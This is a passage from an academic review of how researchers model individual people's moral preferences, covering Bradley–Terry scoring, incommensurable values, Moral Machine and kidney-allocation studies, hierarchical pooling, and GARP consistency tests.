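Dietrich and List use the first part of a theory to distinguish universalists, who hold that the same properties matter everywhere, from relativists, who hold that the properties that matter vary with the situation, which can include local customs. A relativist might think that years of life matter everywhere but that a patient's dependents matter only where custom makes one earner responsible for a large family. A universalist could reach the same verdict about every patient in every country by holding that years of life and having dependents in a place with that custom both matter everywhere. Dietrich and List prove that any relativist theory they can represent has a universalist counterpart with identical verdicts, though the counterpart may need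 properties that refer to the situation.

Researchers comparing cultures therefore can't tell from choices alone whether two countries have different values or share one value that applies differently in each. A model with separate features for each country can fit the same answers as well as a model with one common set of features, some of which depend on local custom.

Whether two individuals seem to differ can also depend on how the features are defined. Alf is Alfie's father and Bert is Bertie's. Both believe that parents should promote every child's welfare but give their own child's welfare twice the weight. If the features are Alfie's welfare and Bertie's welfare, Alf's weights are 2 and 1 and Bert's are 1 and 2, so they seem to disagree. If the features are "my child's welfare" and "the other child's welfare", both men have weights of 2 and 1.

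So two people can give identical verdicts in every possible case and still hold different theories. One might think an act is right because it maximises happiness. The other might think it is right because God wills it, and that God always wills whatever maximises happiness. The two respondents in the kidney example who cared about dependents for different reasons would eventually disagree about some patient, but these two never will. Dreier thinks little is at stake in such cases. Dietrich and List disagree, because people who care about moral reasons want to know why an act is right as well as whether it is. A researcher who wants to know why respondents think an act is right has to ask for their reasons, since collecting more of their choices won't reveal them.

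Schwarz objects in *Dietrich and List on reasons* that Dietrich and List don't give an informative account of what makes one property, and not another, count as the reason for a preference. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee happens to come in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A theory on which only the colour of the cup matters predicts the same choice. Changing the cups would expose this mistake, but this kind of test can't separate two properties that always occur together. A preference model has the same weakness if, say, the older patients in a study are nearly always the ones with dependents.

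### What a score adds to a ranking

A ranking gives the order of options but not the distances between them. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 put three patients in the same order as scores of 100, 2 and 1. The standard Bradley–Terry model does use distances, so a person's answers must meet stricter conditions to fit it. If someone chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, both differences in score are about 1. The difference between A and C must then be about 2, which means choosing A over C 88% of the time. A person who does so only 75% of the time may still have a consistent ranking, but the model can't fit all three percentages.

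Ties also have to carry over, so if A ties with B and B ties with C, A must tie with C. Dietrich and List discuss a relaxed form of utilitarianism on which an option is good enough if it produces at least 80% as much welfare as every alternative. If three patients would gain 10, 8.5 and 7 years from a kidney, this view permits giving it to either patient when the choice is between the first and second, or between the second and third. When the choice is between the first and third, only the first may get it. Equal scores for the first two pairs would force a tie in the third. A model can represent this view by requiring a patient to win by a margin, but then the scores alone no longer determine what is permissible.

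The additive model assumes that a feature counts the same in every case. Dietrich and List quote Jonathan Dancy, who denies that moral reasons work this way. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason against it, but it can be a reason in favour if the law intrudes on private life and breaking it is a protest. In the kidney task, someone might usually count a criminal conviction against a patient, but count it in favour of one who has since spent years helping other offenders. A single weight on convictions can't be both negative and positive. The modeller can add a feature for "conviction followed by reform", and Dietrich and List show that combining properties in this way can always restore an additive form. But someone has to think of the right combinations, and a model with many of them becomes as uninformative as the complete redescription of the cake.

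### Values that people can't or won't trade

A deeper difficulty arises when neither option is better and the two are not equal, as with the poor life in a democracy and the secure life without political freedom. Joseph Raz calls such options incommensurable. Ruth Chang thinks they can still be compared but are "on a par", which is different from being equal. For example, a respondent might think that neither patient A, who has two small children, nor patient B, who has waited nine years, has the stronger claim. The respondent might still think so if B would gain one extra month of life, even though the extra month strengthens B's claim.

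Dietrich and List can represent this by calling an option permissible if no other option beats it, which makes it permissible to choose either patient. They also show that treating incomparable options as tied gives the same verdicts. But A then ties with B both with and without the extra month, and no score can produce both ties.

The modeller's best reply is that the respondent does have an exact rate of exchange between children and waiting time, but doesn't know it to within a month. The Bradley–Terry rule then predicts that the respondent will choose each option about half the time in both cases. People with incomparable values might well make the same forced choices, so such choices can't refute this reply. The reply is less convincing if the respondent has thought hard, knows all the facts and still denies that any such rate exists.

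Absolute priority is the opposite problem, because the person has a ranking and never hesitates. Suppose someone would always put a patient who will otherwise die this week ahead of one who won't, and would use years of life only to break ties. With a weight of 0.1 per year and a maximum of 30 years, the years can add at most 3 to a score, so a weight of 4 on urgency keeps every patient in the right order. But if the less urgent patient would gain 30 more years, the scores differ by only 1, and the Bradley–Terry rule predicts that the person will choose that patient 27% of the time. A larger weight on urgency lowers this probability, but no finite weight reduces it to zero.

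*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes recasting an absolute ban on lying as, roughly, each agent giving infinite disvalue to their own lies. Two lies are then no worse than one, and the slightest risk of lying outweighs everything else. Dreier's version avoids the first problem by comparing options on the forbidden act first and on everything else only if they tie. The best defence of ordinary, finite weights appeals to risk. Few people would let one patient lose 30 years of life to raise an urgent patient's chance of survival by one in a million. Someone who refuses that trade gives urgency a finite weight, even if it is very large.

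Protected values are values that people refuse to trade, particularly for money. In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca proposed that these values come from rules about action, meaning that people object to taking part in certain transactions as well as to the results. A person might hold that nobody should sell a kidney, however many lives a market would save. If that person gave absolute priority to reducing the number of sales, they would approve of selling one kidney to prevent ten other sales, but someone with a protected value may refuse to make even that one sale.

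A modeller can answer that "I take part in a sale" is another feature with a large negative weight. Refusing a trade in a survey also has no consequences, while a health service with a fixed budget has to trade money for lives. People who refuse may also doubt that a market would save anyone, so their answer would reflect a factual belief. These are good reasons to be wary of taking every refusal literally, but having to choose doesn't prove that a person has a stable rate of exchange.

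### Several priorities about a whole rule

Flanigan and Si's model of one person includes both difficulties, the influence of other cases and the inability to decide. It starts from decision rules, each of which specifies what to do in every possible case. A person has several priorities, such as saving the most people, protecting family or sharing benefits fairly. Each priority gives each rule as a whole a utility, and the priorities have weights that add up to 1.

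Survey questions, however, are about single cases. To work out what a priority implies for one case, the model calculates how much better or worse the whole rule becomes when only the decision in that case changes. The result can depend on the rest of the rule, so the model repeats the calculation for every possible way of deciding the other cases and combines the results into one number for each priority, such as the average.

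Their simplest example has two people, a and b, and two goods to give out. An egalitarian priority assigns a utility of 1 to rules that give each person one good and 0 to rules that give one person both. The question is who should get the first good.

| If the second good goes to | Utility of giving the first to a | Utility of giving the first to b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 |

Giving the first good to b gains 1 in the top row and loses 1 in the bottom row. The two cancel, so the priority on equality has no effect on the answer. The same is true of the question about the second good. Suppose the respondent is related to a and puts a weight of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on family. Every answer will reflect only the preference for family. A standard learner will recommend giving both goods to a, which has a total utility of 0.1 under the respondent's own weights. Giving one good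 to each person would score 0.95. More answers don't help, because someone who cared only about family would give the same answers.

Proportionality can mislead a learner even when it affects the answers. Suppose a person wants *a* to get 55% of the benefits and *b* to get 45%. With two goods, the best rule is to give one to each. But when asked who should get each good, the person averages over what might happen to the other one. Giving both to *b* would miss the target by more than giving both to *a*, so the person answers "*a*" to both questions. The learner finds that a simple preference for *a* fits these answers perfectly, and gives both goods to *a*.

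These results assume that people consider all the possible ways of deciding the other cases and treat them alike. A real respondent may instead have a particular background in mind. Someone who believes that hospitals usually pass over poor patients might choose the poor patient every time, and their concern for fairness would affect their answers. The learner would still incorrectly treat that concern as a fixed preference for poor patients, and the learned preference would persist after the injustice had ended.

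### Conflict and indifference

The rest of the model deals with indecision. It adds up the evidence for each option separately. The sum of the two totals measures how much is at stake for the person, and the difference measures how clearly the evidence favors one option. If the sum is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the sum reaches the threshold but the difference is too small a fraction of it, the person is in conflict.

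Here is an example with invented weights of 0.55 on saving more people and 0.45 on family, and both thresholds at 0.25.

| Choice | Evidence for each option | Sum | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 strangers or the respondent's mother | 0.55 and 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.10 | Conflict |
| An old sandwich or a plastic bag | 0.01 and 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Indifference |
| Five strangers or one stranger | 0.55 and 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Decided |

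The Bradley–Terry rule uses only the difference, so it gives the first two choices nearly equal probabilities, 52% and 50%.

Flanigan and Si prove that the standard model, Bradley–Terry, is a special case of theirs. Their model gives exactly the same probabilities as a model with one score for each option if both thresholds are zero and if what each priority favours in one case, and how strongly, never depends on the other cases. Any such score model can also be rewritten as a priority model with these restrictions. Bradley–Terry is therefore correct for people who can always decide and whose concerns are all about single cases.

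To see how much indecision matters, they ran simulations with 40 randomly drawn sets of weights on five features. A learning program chose each question to be as informative as possible. In one test, the simulated people had to answer even when undecided, and did so by tossing a coin, following their most important feature, or favouring the candidate most like themselves. The learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Decisions based on these weights lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the utility at stake on average, but 17% to 39% in the worst single decision.

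In another test, the simulated people could report that they were undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the weights, which can be at most 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100. The standard method had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even with simulated people who followed the Bradley–Terry rule exactly. Discarding the undecided answers was worse, with an error of 0.34. A report of conflict narrows down the weights more than a decisive answer does, because it shows that the two sides are nearly level rather than only which side is ahead. Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference barely improved the estimates.

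Forced choices still did better than allowing reports of indecision when the simulated people were undecided about nearly everything. The simulations also assume that people report their indecision accurately, apart from some noise. Participants in kidney experiments often report indecision when they can, but some may do so to save effort. A program that picks its questions cleverly may benefit more from these reports than a survey with random questions would.

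### Limits on moral computation

All these models assume that the person has considered everything relevant in a case. People have limited time and attention, and Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe what that does to moral reasoning. They distinguish breadth, the number of people and relationships that someone takes into account, from depth, the number of steps ahead that they follow the consequences. In their simplest cost model, breadth b and depth H must fit within a budget B:

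αb + βbH^p ≤ B

Here α is the effort of keeping track of each person or relationship, β is the effort of following it forward, and p, which is at least 1, determines how fast that effort rises with depth. With α, β and p all equal to 1 and a budget of 120, someone who considers 10 people and relationships can look 11 steps ahead, while someone who considers 40 can look only two.

Their worked example is an online network with two extremists, two moderates and one user who connects them. A moderator can sanction just the extremists, or the connecting user as well. If the moderator looks two steps ahead, the harsher option seems better, with a value of −0.088 against −0.297 for the milder one. Ten steps ahead, resentment has built up and the order reverses, with −0.715 for the harsher option and −0.581 for the milder one. The milder option is also better when the moderator looks ahead without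 limit. Low breadth can cause the same mistake as looking only two steps ahead. A moderator who lumps the connecting user together with the extremists has to treat all three alike, and so can't choose the milder option.

Kanwal and colleagues interpret ethical theories as ways of saving effort. A utilitarian considers many people and simply adds up their welfare. A contractualist considers few people but examines the worst-off person's objection in depth. Rule-based ethics gives forbidden acts a value of minus infinity, so nobody has to evaluate them. With enough rules and people to consider, every act may break some rule, which creates a moral dilemma. The researchers call these descriptions schematic, and few Kantians would accept this account of their theory.

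The framework assumes that a correct moral score exists and is a sum of terms for people and relationships, so it provides no evidence for such a score. Its more useful implication is that people with the same values can disagree because they trace consequences to different depths or include different people. In the kidney task, one respondent might consider what happens to a patient's children while another considers only the patient. Their fitted weights on dependents would differ, perhaps 0.4 and 0, even if they care equally about children. A researcher could test for this by describing the effects on the children to both respondents and asking again. If the weights converge, the respondents differed in how far they had thought the case through, and a model fitted to their first answers would have represented that as a difference in values.

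## Choice experiments that fit a model to each person

Fitting a model to one person requires many answers from that person, but most experiments collect few. A Moral Machine session has 13 questions, while a model with a separate weight for every kind of character has at least 20 weights. Researchers can supplement each person's answers with information about other people, or bring participants into a laboratory and ask each of them a hundred questions or more.

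### More weights than answers

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) fitted a separate additive model to each of 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine, using 18,254,285 answers. Twenty of each model's 23 features count the characters of each kind, one counts all the characters, and two record whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians and whether they are crossing legally.

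That leaves about 14 answers for 23 weights, so many different sets of weights will usually fit all of a person's answers. More answers wouldn't fully solve the problem. The total is the sum of the 20 character counts, so adding 0.5 to the weight on the total and subtracting 0.5 from the weight on every character changes no prediction.

Noothigattu and colleagues simulated 20 voters with known weights to find out how many answers such models need. They checked how often the fitted models led to the same collective choice among five options as the true weights did. With 10 features, the two agreed 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100. With 20 features, the figures were 74.6% and 88.2%. Individual errors partly cancel in a collective choice, so the models of single voters were presumably less accurate than this.

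To make a collective decision, they average the weights of all the visitors and choose the option with the highest score. They prove that this option would also win under most common voting rules. On the Moral Machine data, averaging picked the same option as a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of choices between two options. This comparison tests the averaging, but not whether each model accurately represents its visitor.

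Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 answers may be too few. They point to a related project on distributing donated food in Pittsburgh, where many participants answered up to 100 questions and the models predicted roughly 90% of comparisons correctly. Those participants were donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, so they may also have answered more carefully than casual website visitors.

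### Borrowing from the group

Children also have little data, because they have to work out how to treat people they have never met after seeing a few adults make a few decisions. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, proposed that children do this by inferring the weights adults give to different moral principles. These principles concern how much other people's welfare counts, for example how much more it counts if the person is a relative. Societies weight kinship differently, so hiring a brother is regarded as corruption in some, while people in others would be appalled if someone hired a stranger instead. A child who sees an adult help a cousin before a neighbour can infer a high weight on kinship and expect the adult to favour other relatives too.

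In the theory, children form their own weights by adopting the values of people they care about. They also adjust their weights to fit their feelings about particular individuals, so someone who grows fond of one outsider may come to value outsiders in general. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues explored these ideas in simulations, which can show that moral learning could work this way but not that children actually learn like this.

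Kim and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, use a statistical program in place of the child to infer a person's weights from a few answers. Their model leaves out changes in values, so each visitor to the Moral Machine has one fixed set of weights. It translates the characters and circumstances of each outcome, such as a red light, into general features, which cuts the number of weights from 24 to 18 and makes each answer more informative. For example, a visitor's choice to save a female doctor is also evidence about how they value male doctors.

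The next step connects the visitors to each other:

w_i ~ Normal(w^g, Σ^g)

Here w_i is person *i*'s list of 18 weights and w^g is the group norm. In this model, people's weights follow a bell curve around the group norm. Σ^g is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each weight varies within the group and which weights tend to vary together. For instance, people who give babies a high weight probably give pregnant women one too. Suppose the two weights vary equally and have a correlation of 0.8. If a visitor's weight on babies is 0.5 above the group norm, the best guess for their weight on pregnant women is 0.4 above the norm, even if they have never judged a case involving a pregnant woman.

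To judge how well a set of weights fits, Kim and colleagues calculate its likelihood, the probability of getting exactly the answers that the person gave. If *y* is 1 when the person chooses to swerve and 0 when they choose to stay, and *p* is the model's probability of swerving, the likelihood is the product over all scenarios of:

p^y × (1 − p)^(1 − y)

For example, if the model gives a visitor a 0.7 probability of swerving in one scenario and 0.4 in another, and the visitor swerves in the first and stays in the second, the likelihood is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The program multiplies this by how common such weights are in the group, so typical weights can score higher than less typical ones that fit the answers slightly better. It estimates the group norm and the covariance matrix at the same time, from everyone's answers.

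### How pooling changes one person's weights

A single weight is enough to show the effect. Suppose the group norm is 0.8 and the variance within the group, a measure of how widely its members differ, is 0.25. One member's own answers suggest a weight of 0.2. That estimate has a variance too, which measures how uncertain it is and falls as the person answers more questions. The hierarchical model takes an average of the two numbers, and the one with the smaller variance counts for more:

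weight = (0.8 / 0.25 + 0.2 / v) / (1 / 0.25 + 1 / v)

Here *v* is the variance of the person's own estimate. If *v* is 0.75 after a few answers, the result is 0.65, and the model treats the person as a fairly typical member of the group. If *v* falls to 0.05 after many answers, the result is 0.30, which is close to the estimate from the person's own answers.

This is a sensible way to predict people's answers, because someone we know little about probably resembles their neighbours. But it causes problems when researchers compare individuals from different countries. Suppose someone in a second country, where the group norm is 0 and the variance is the same, gives the same answers.

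| Variance of the person's own estimate | Weight if the group norm is 0.8 | Weight if the group norm is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (few answers) | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 (many answers) | 0.30 | 0.17 |

With few answers, the two people's fitted models differ by 0.6 even though they answered identically. The difference comes entirely from the group the researcher assigned them to, which on the Moral Machine depends on where their device was. A person whose views are unusual for their country also has to answer many more questions than someone with typical views before their model reflects what they think.

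Kim and colleagues illustrate the method with 1,287 answers from 99 randomly chosen respondents in Denmark. They estimate a Danish norm and show three respondents whose weights differ from it and from each other. Because pooling pulls each person's estimated weights towards the norm, the remaining differences are less likely to be due to chance in a few answers than they would be in models fitted separately.

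To compare the hierarchical model with three simpler ones, they randomly selected 10,000 visitors from the whole site and kept each one's first 13 answers. They drew groups of 4 to 128 people, fitted the models to each person's first eight answers, and predicted the last five.

| Model | What has a weight | Whose weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shared character weights | Characters and circumstances | One set for everyone |
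| Shared feature weights | General features | One set for everyone |
| Separate individuals | General features | A set for each person, from that person's answers alone |
| Hierarchical model | General features | A set for each person, estimated together with the group norm |

The hierarchical model and both shared models predicted better as the groups grew. The separate models did not improve, because they estimate each person's weights without using other people's answers. Kim and colleagues think the hierarchical model outperformed the shared feature weights because it allows for individual differences, and outperformed the separate models because it uses the group norm. But part of either lead might come from its covariance matrix, which the simpler models lack.

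The result supports pooling, but it is not evidence about culture, because the model's groups were random samples of visitors from around the world. Testing whether national norms help would require comparing Danes pooled with Danes against Danes pooled with a random mixture of people. The order of the questions may also matter, because the model was fitted to each person's early choices. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) cautions that a person's first few choices can be unstable and may not reflect their later preferences.

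Kim and colleagues also looked at how long people took to answer. In 22,451 judgments by 1,727 respondents in the United States, people answered faster when the model's probability was far from one half. Kim and colleagues take this as support for the idea that the model describes how people resolve dilemmas. The result does suggest that the scores capture how hard a choice is, but any model that predicts choices well would probably show the same pattern. A scenario with many characters may also take longer because there is more to look at.

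### Finding features that a simple model misses

Pooling can't help if the model lacks a feature that people care about. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, searched for such features with a neural network, a program that learns its own combinations of the inputs. They used 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car is about to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their simple model had 22 weights, one for each kind of character, one for having to swerve and one for crossing illegally. It predicted 75.6% of held-out answers correctly, while the network, with more than 3,000 adjustable numbers, predicted 76.8%.

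Modellers usually look for missing features in the cases where their predictions are furthest from the data, but in a very large data set, many of those cases are flukes. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants let the car kill four people to save a dog and three cats. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 very similar dilemmas, in which only 11.3% to 25.5% of participants sacrificed the humans. Adding a feature to explain the 99.4% would have made the simple model worse. The network was trained on all the similar cases and predicted that 16.8% would sacrifice the humans, so Agrawal and colleagues compared the simple model with the network instead of with the raw data.

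*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), a shorter paper by the same three researchers, gives examples of what this comparison turned up.

| Choice | Participants | Simple model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving a pregnant woman crossing illegally over a cat crossing legally | 77.9% | 41.1% | 79.7% |
| Saving an old man crossing legally over a boy crossing illegally | 35.0% | 64.7% | 34.1% |

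In the first of these dilemmas, the car has to swerve to save the woman. In the simple model, the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally add up to more than the difference in value between a woman and a cat, so the model predicts that most people will save the cat. The researchers corrected this by adding one feature for choices between humans and animals and another for choices between old and young. Each of these features depends on both options together.

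Over four rounds of such corrections, Agrawal and colleagues raised the simple model's accuracy to 76.8%, the same as the network's. Some of the new features were exceptions to earlier ones. For example, the preference for humans over animals was much weaker when the human was a criminal. They then preregistered predictions from three of their discoveries and tested them on new participants. In choices between a human and a dog, people saved criminals less often than other humans in all 18 comparisons.

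Another experiment tested an assumption of additive models. If both groups gain one adult, the adults should cancel out and the choice between a child and an old person should stay the same. It usually did, but it changed when the child's group was crossing illegally. People seemed to excuse a child who crossed illegally alone, and to excuse the group less when an adult was with the child. The researchers found three of the four differences they predicted, and found no difference in seven of the eight cases where they predicted none.

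The last experiment included some dilemmas with no crossing signal, so participants couldn't tell whether a pedestrian was breaking the law. In these dilemmas, when the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, answers fell about halfway between those for legal and illegal crossing. When it was heading for a man or a large person, participants answered almost as if that pedestrian were crossing illegally. A model with one fixed weight on illegal crossing would miss this, because the effect depends on who is in the road.

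Some of the features may reflect the survey as much as the participants' morality. The first six features that Agrawal and colleagues added, including humans versus animals and old versus young, are contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers built into its scenarios. People who see two groups that differ only in age may pay more attention to age than they would in a real crash with a mixed crowd.

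All of these models also use a single set of weights for everyone. Predicting the majority's answer to every dilemma would be right 80.4% of the time, and even that figure is somewhat inflated because the majorities were calculated from the same answers being predicted. The remaining answers come from people who disagreed with the majority or who answered carelessly. To predict the disagreements, a model needs information about the individual.

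### When only the order matters

The accuracy the weights need depends on their use. Freedman and colleagues put their pooled scores for eight kinds of patient into a simulated kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. The program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the scores only to choose among solutions that achieve that number.

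Over 20 simulated runs of five years each, the program found a kidney for about 62% of patients whether or not it used the scores. All eight kinds of patient were equally likely to be matched without the scores, but with them the program matched the highest-ranked patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked. Almost all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match, such as those in which the patient has blood type O.

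Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores, which ran from 1 down to 0.003, with evenly spaced scores from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order. The results hardly changed, so getting the ranking right is enough for this use.

That conclusion depends on the program never giving up a transplant. If it had to choose between one patient of the highest-ranked kind, with a score of 1, and two of the second-ranked kind, with scores of 0.236 each, it would choose the one patient using the original scores and the two using evenly spaced scores. Freedman and colleagues declined to use the scores for such decisions because no participant had compared different numbers of patients. They also warn that the scores don't measure how much more important it is to save one patient than another. The highest-ranked patient scores more than four times as high as the next because people almost always chose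 that patient, but that doesn't make saving them four times as important.

Possibly no participant compromised between age, drinking and cancer, even though the pooled ranking looks like a compromise. Subtracting 4 points for being 70, 3 for heavy drinking and 2 for past skin cancer reproduces the pooled order of all eight patients. But if half of the participants always decided by age first and the other half by drinking first, the first half would always choose a 30-year-old heavy drinker who has had cancer over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks, and the second half would always choose the 70-year-old. The pooled scores would still put the 70-year-old ahead, because that patient wins more of the comparisons with the other six.

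### Laboratory studies of single participants

Laboratory experiments avoid much of this by asking each person many similar questions. Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, asked 25 students in Zurich whether to end a coma patient's life support and use the organs to save between one and ten other people. The patient's past ranged from no criminal record to serial killing. For each participant they fitted the formula:

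value = N / (1 + K × D)

Here N is the number of people who could be saved, D is the participant's own rating of how deserving the patient is, from 0 to 100, and K is the participant's discount rate. Suppose six people could be saved and the participant rates the patient 50. For someone with a K of 0.1, the six lives have a value of 6 / 6 = 1. For someone with a K of 1, the value is only about 0.12, so that person is much less willing to sacrifice the patient. The participants' fitted rates varied widely, from 0.093 to 7.08.

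The curves fitted very well, with an average R² of 0.96 (1 is a perfect fit). The same participants also chose between 20 Swiss francs immediately and a larger sum later, and a formula of the same form fitted those choices just as well. But participants' discount rates for money were almost uncorrelated with their rates for lives (r = −0.05), and the values from the two tasks corresponded to activity in different parts of the brain. Ugazio and colleagues conclude that people value lives and money by at least partly separate processes. With 25 people, a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected, and the tasks differed in more than their moral content. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer a shared process from a shared formula, and the researchers themselves say such models mainly summarise patterns of choice.

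In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, Zoh, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed a task to separate three moral views that earlier dilemmas had mixed together. In a typical trolley problem, sacrificing a person harms them through a deliberate act and also leaves them worst off. A respondent who refuses might object to the act, as a strict Kantian would, or might be following the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the position of the worst-off.

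The 68 participants in South Korea decided who should undergo a cold-pressor test, which is painful exposure to water at 4 °C. They could give one person a long test or give three or four people shorter tests that together lasted at least as long. The Rawlsian choice is to spare the one person, which limits the worst individual harm, while the utilitarian choice is to test only that person, which keeps the total down. Each of 50 pairs of options appeared three times, once with no default, once with the one person harmed unless the participant intervened, and once with the group harmed unless the participant intervened. A Kantian should tend not to intervene.

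The researchers told participants that one of their choices might really be carried out. This was untrue, but most participants believed it. The researchers also told participants to follow their own preferences and that there were no right answers. The task therefore measured what people preferred to do, which might not be what they thought was right.

Participants spared the one person 59% of the time. They showed no general preference for the default, though they made the Rawlsian choice more often when it was the default. Zoh and colleagues then fitted a hierarchical model in which the score difference in favour of harming the one person is:

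(1 − α) × (extra total harm to the group) − α × (extra harm to the one person + φ)

The weight α runs from 0, for a pure utilitarian, to 1, for someone who looks only at the worst individual harm. The researchers interpret φ as the participant's view of how much extra harm one person could reasonably accept. Suppose the choice is between 100 seconds for one person and 60 seconds for each of three. The group's total is 80 seconds more than the one person's, but the one person would bear 40 seconds more than each member of the group. With the average values, an α of 0.95 and a φ of about −10, the difference is 0.05 × 80 − 0.95 × (40 − 10) = −24.5, so the model predicts that the participant will probably spare the one person. If φ were −50, the difference would be +13.5 and the prediction would reverse.

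This also explains how α can be as high as 0.95 when only 59% of choices are Rawlsian. When the one person's extra harm is 10 seconds or less, the average participant's scores favour harming that person.

Zoh and colleagues compared models by estimating how well each would predict answers left out of the fitting. The model above did far better than versions with α fixed at 0 or 1, so people were weighing both kinds of harm. Dropping φ also made the predictions worse, but by much less. Values of φ varied widely between people and were only weakly related to their values of α.

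The results support a second dimension of individual difference, but the interpretation of φ is more speculative. In the formula, φ only adds a constant lean towards harming the one person or the group, whatever the amounts. A participant might lean this way because of a view about what others could reasonably accept, or simply because they dislike picking on one person. Predicted and observed shares of Rawlsian choices have a correlation of 0.99, but this is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because adjusting φ lets the model match almost any participant's overall share. The formula also has no term for the default, although the default influenced people's choices.

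Zoh and colleagues recruited their participants, who were in their early twenties on average, through a university website. The researchers caution that the strength of the Rawlsian preference may not carry over to other cultures. They hope others will use the task elsewhere to see whether the same two dimensions appear.

### Fit, process and transfer

High accuracy means little without a baseline. Most people save humans over pets, so a model with no information about a particular visitor will still predict many of that visitor's answers. The best evidence for an individual model is that it predicts a person's held-out answers better than shared weights do, which is why the comparison in Kim and colleagues' test is more informative than any single percentage. No model reaches 100%, partly because people sometimes answer the same question differently on another day.

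Even perfect predictions wouldn't reveal how someone decides. For instance, a person might compare patients by age and consider drinking and cancer only when the ages are equal. An additive model with a large enough weight on age would rank the patients in the same order, even though it adds up all the features and the person often looks only at age. Models in which people first simplify the features and then compare them can also match these choices.

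A poor fit is just as ambiguous. It may be due to carelessness, but Flanigan and Si point out that a person with a steady concern for how a rule treats everyone overall can also look inconsistent when asked about one case at a time.

A harder test would be to fit a person's weights in one kind of dilemma and use them to predict that person's choices in another. Kim and colleagues propose this as future work, since features such as age and the number of lives at stake are not specific to cars. If the weight a person gives to age in crash dilemmas also predicted their choices between kidney patients, that would be much better evidence of a lasting moral outlook than slightly more accurate predictions about crashes.

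## Tests of whether a person's moral choices are consistent and stable

The weights fitted to a person's answers mean little if those answers contradict each other or would have been different a day later. Researchers test for contradictions by checking whether any single way of scoring the options could account for all of a person's choices. They test for stability by asking the same person the same question again.

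### Choices that no score can produce

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) applies when people must trade one good against another within a limited budget. Suppose the goods are lives in two groups. A person has a budget of 10 to save them, and the cost of saving one life in each group changes between two decisions. The notation (4, 2) means saving four people in group 1 and two in group 2.

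| Cost per life in groups 1 and 2 | Choice | Cost of the choice | Alternative | Cost of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (2, 4) | 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10 | (4, 2) | 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8 |
| 2 and 1 | (4, 2) | 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10 | (2, 4) | 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 8 |

At costs of 1 and 2, the person picked (2, 4) when they could have picked (4, 2) and used the remaining 2 to save one more person in group 2, making (4, 3). So (2, 4) must score at least as high as (4, 3). If an extra life always raises the score, (4, 3) scores higher than (4, 2), so (2, 4) does too. At costs of 2 and 1, the person picked (4, 2) when they could have afforded (3, 4), so by the same reasoning (4, 2) scores higher than (2, 4). These results contradict each other, so no single score fits both choices.

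Picking (4, 3) at the first costs and (3, 4) at the second would have been consistent. Each pick would have cost 10 and the alternative 11, so the person would never have turned down an option they could afford and later preferred.

GARP also covers longer chains of choices. If someone picks x when y is available, and picks y when z is available, they must not pick z when x is available with some of the budget left over. A set of choices passes if and only if the person could have made all of them by maximising a single score that rises with every extra life saved. The test allows any weights on the groups, so someone who cares only about group 1 passes.

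A violation can be deliberate. In both decisions above, the person spends 8 of the 10 on the group that is more expensive to save, perhaps because they think the people who are hardest to help have the strongest claim. A score could represent that rule only if the description of each option included the circumstances of the choice, as with Sen's polite dinner guest.

*Giving according to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) applied the test to generosity. Participants divided tokens between themselves and another person, and the experimenters varied how much a token was worth to each person. The great majority chose consistently, so a score that includes the other person's gain can describe their giving. But that score mixes what people want for themselves with what they think they owe to others.

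### A war with compromise options

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) tests judgements about what is right with a dilemma about a war that country A is certain to win. Country A can keep fighting with conventional weapons, which will kill many soldiers on both sides, or bomb the other country's cities, which will kill civilians but end the war sooner. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers will die if there is no bombing, and sacrificing 4 million civilians would save them all. Unlike in ordinary trolley problems, participants could also choose a compromise, such as the deaths of 2 million civilians and 3 million soldiers.

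The 21 scenarios varied the number of soldiers at risk, from 2 to 7 million, and the number saved per civilian death, from 1.17 to 7. Six scenarios offered only the two extremes. Each participant answered all 21 twice. In the basic version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other version, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Participants were instructed to give the answer they felt was morally right, even if they thought otherwise.

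All 1,745 participants were adults in the United States, so the results can't show whether people elsewhere judge as consistently.

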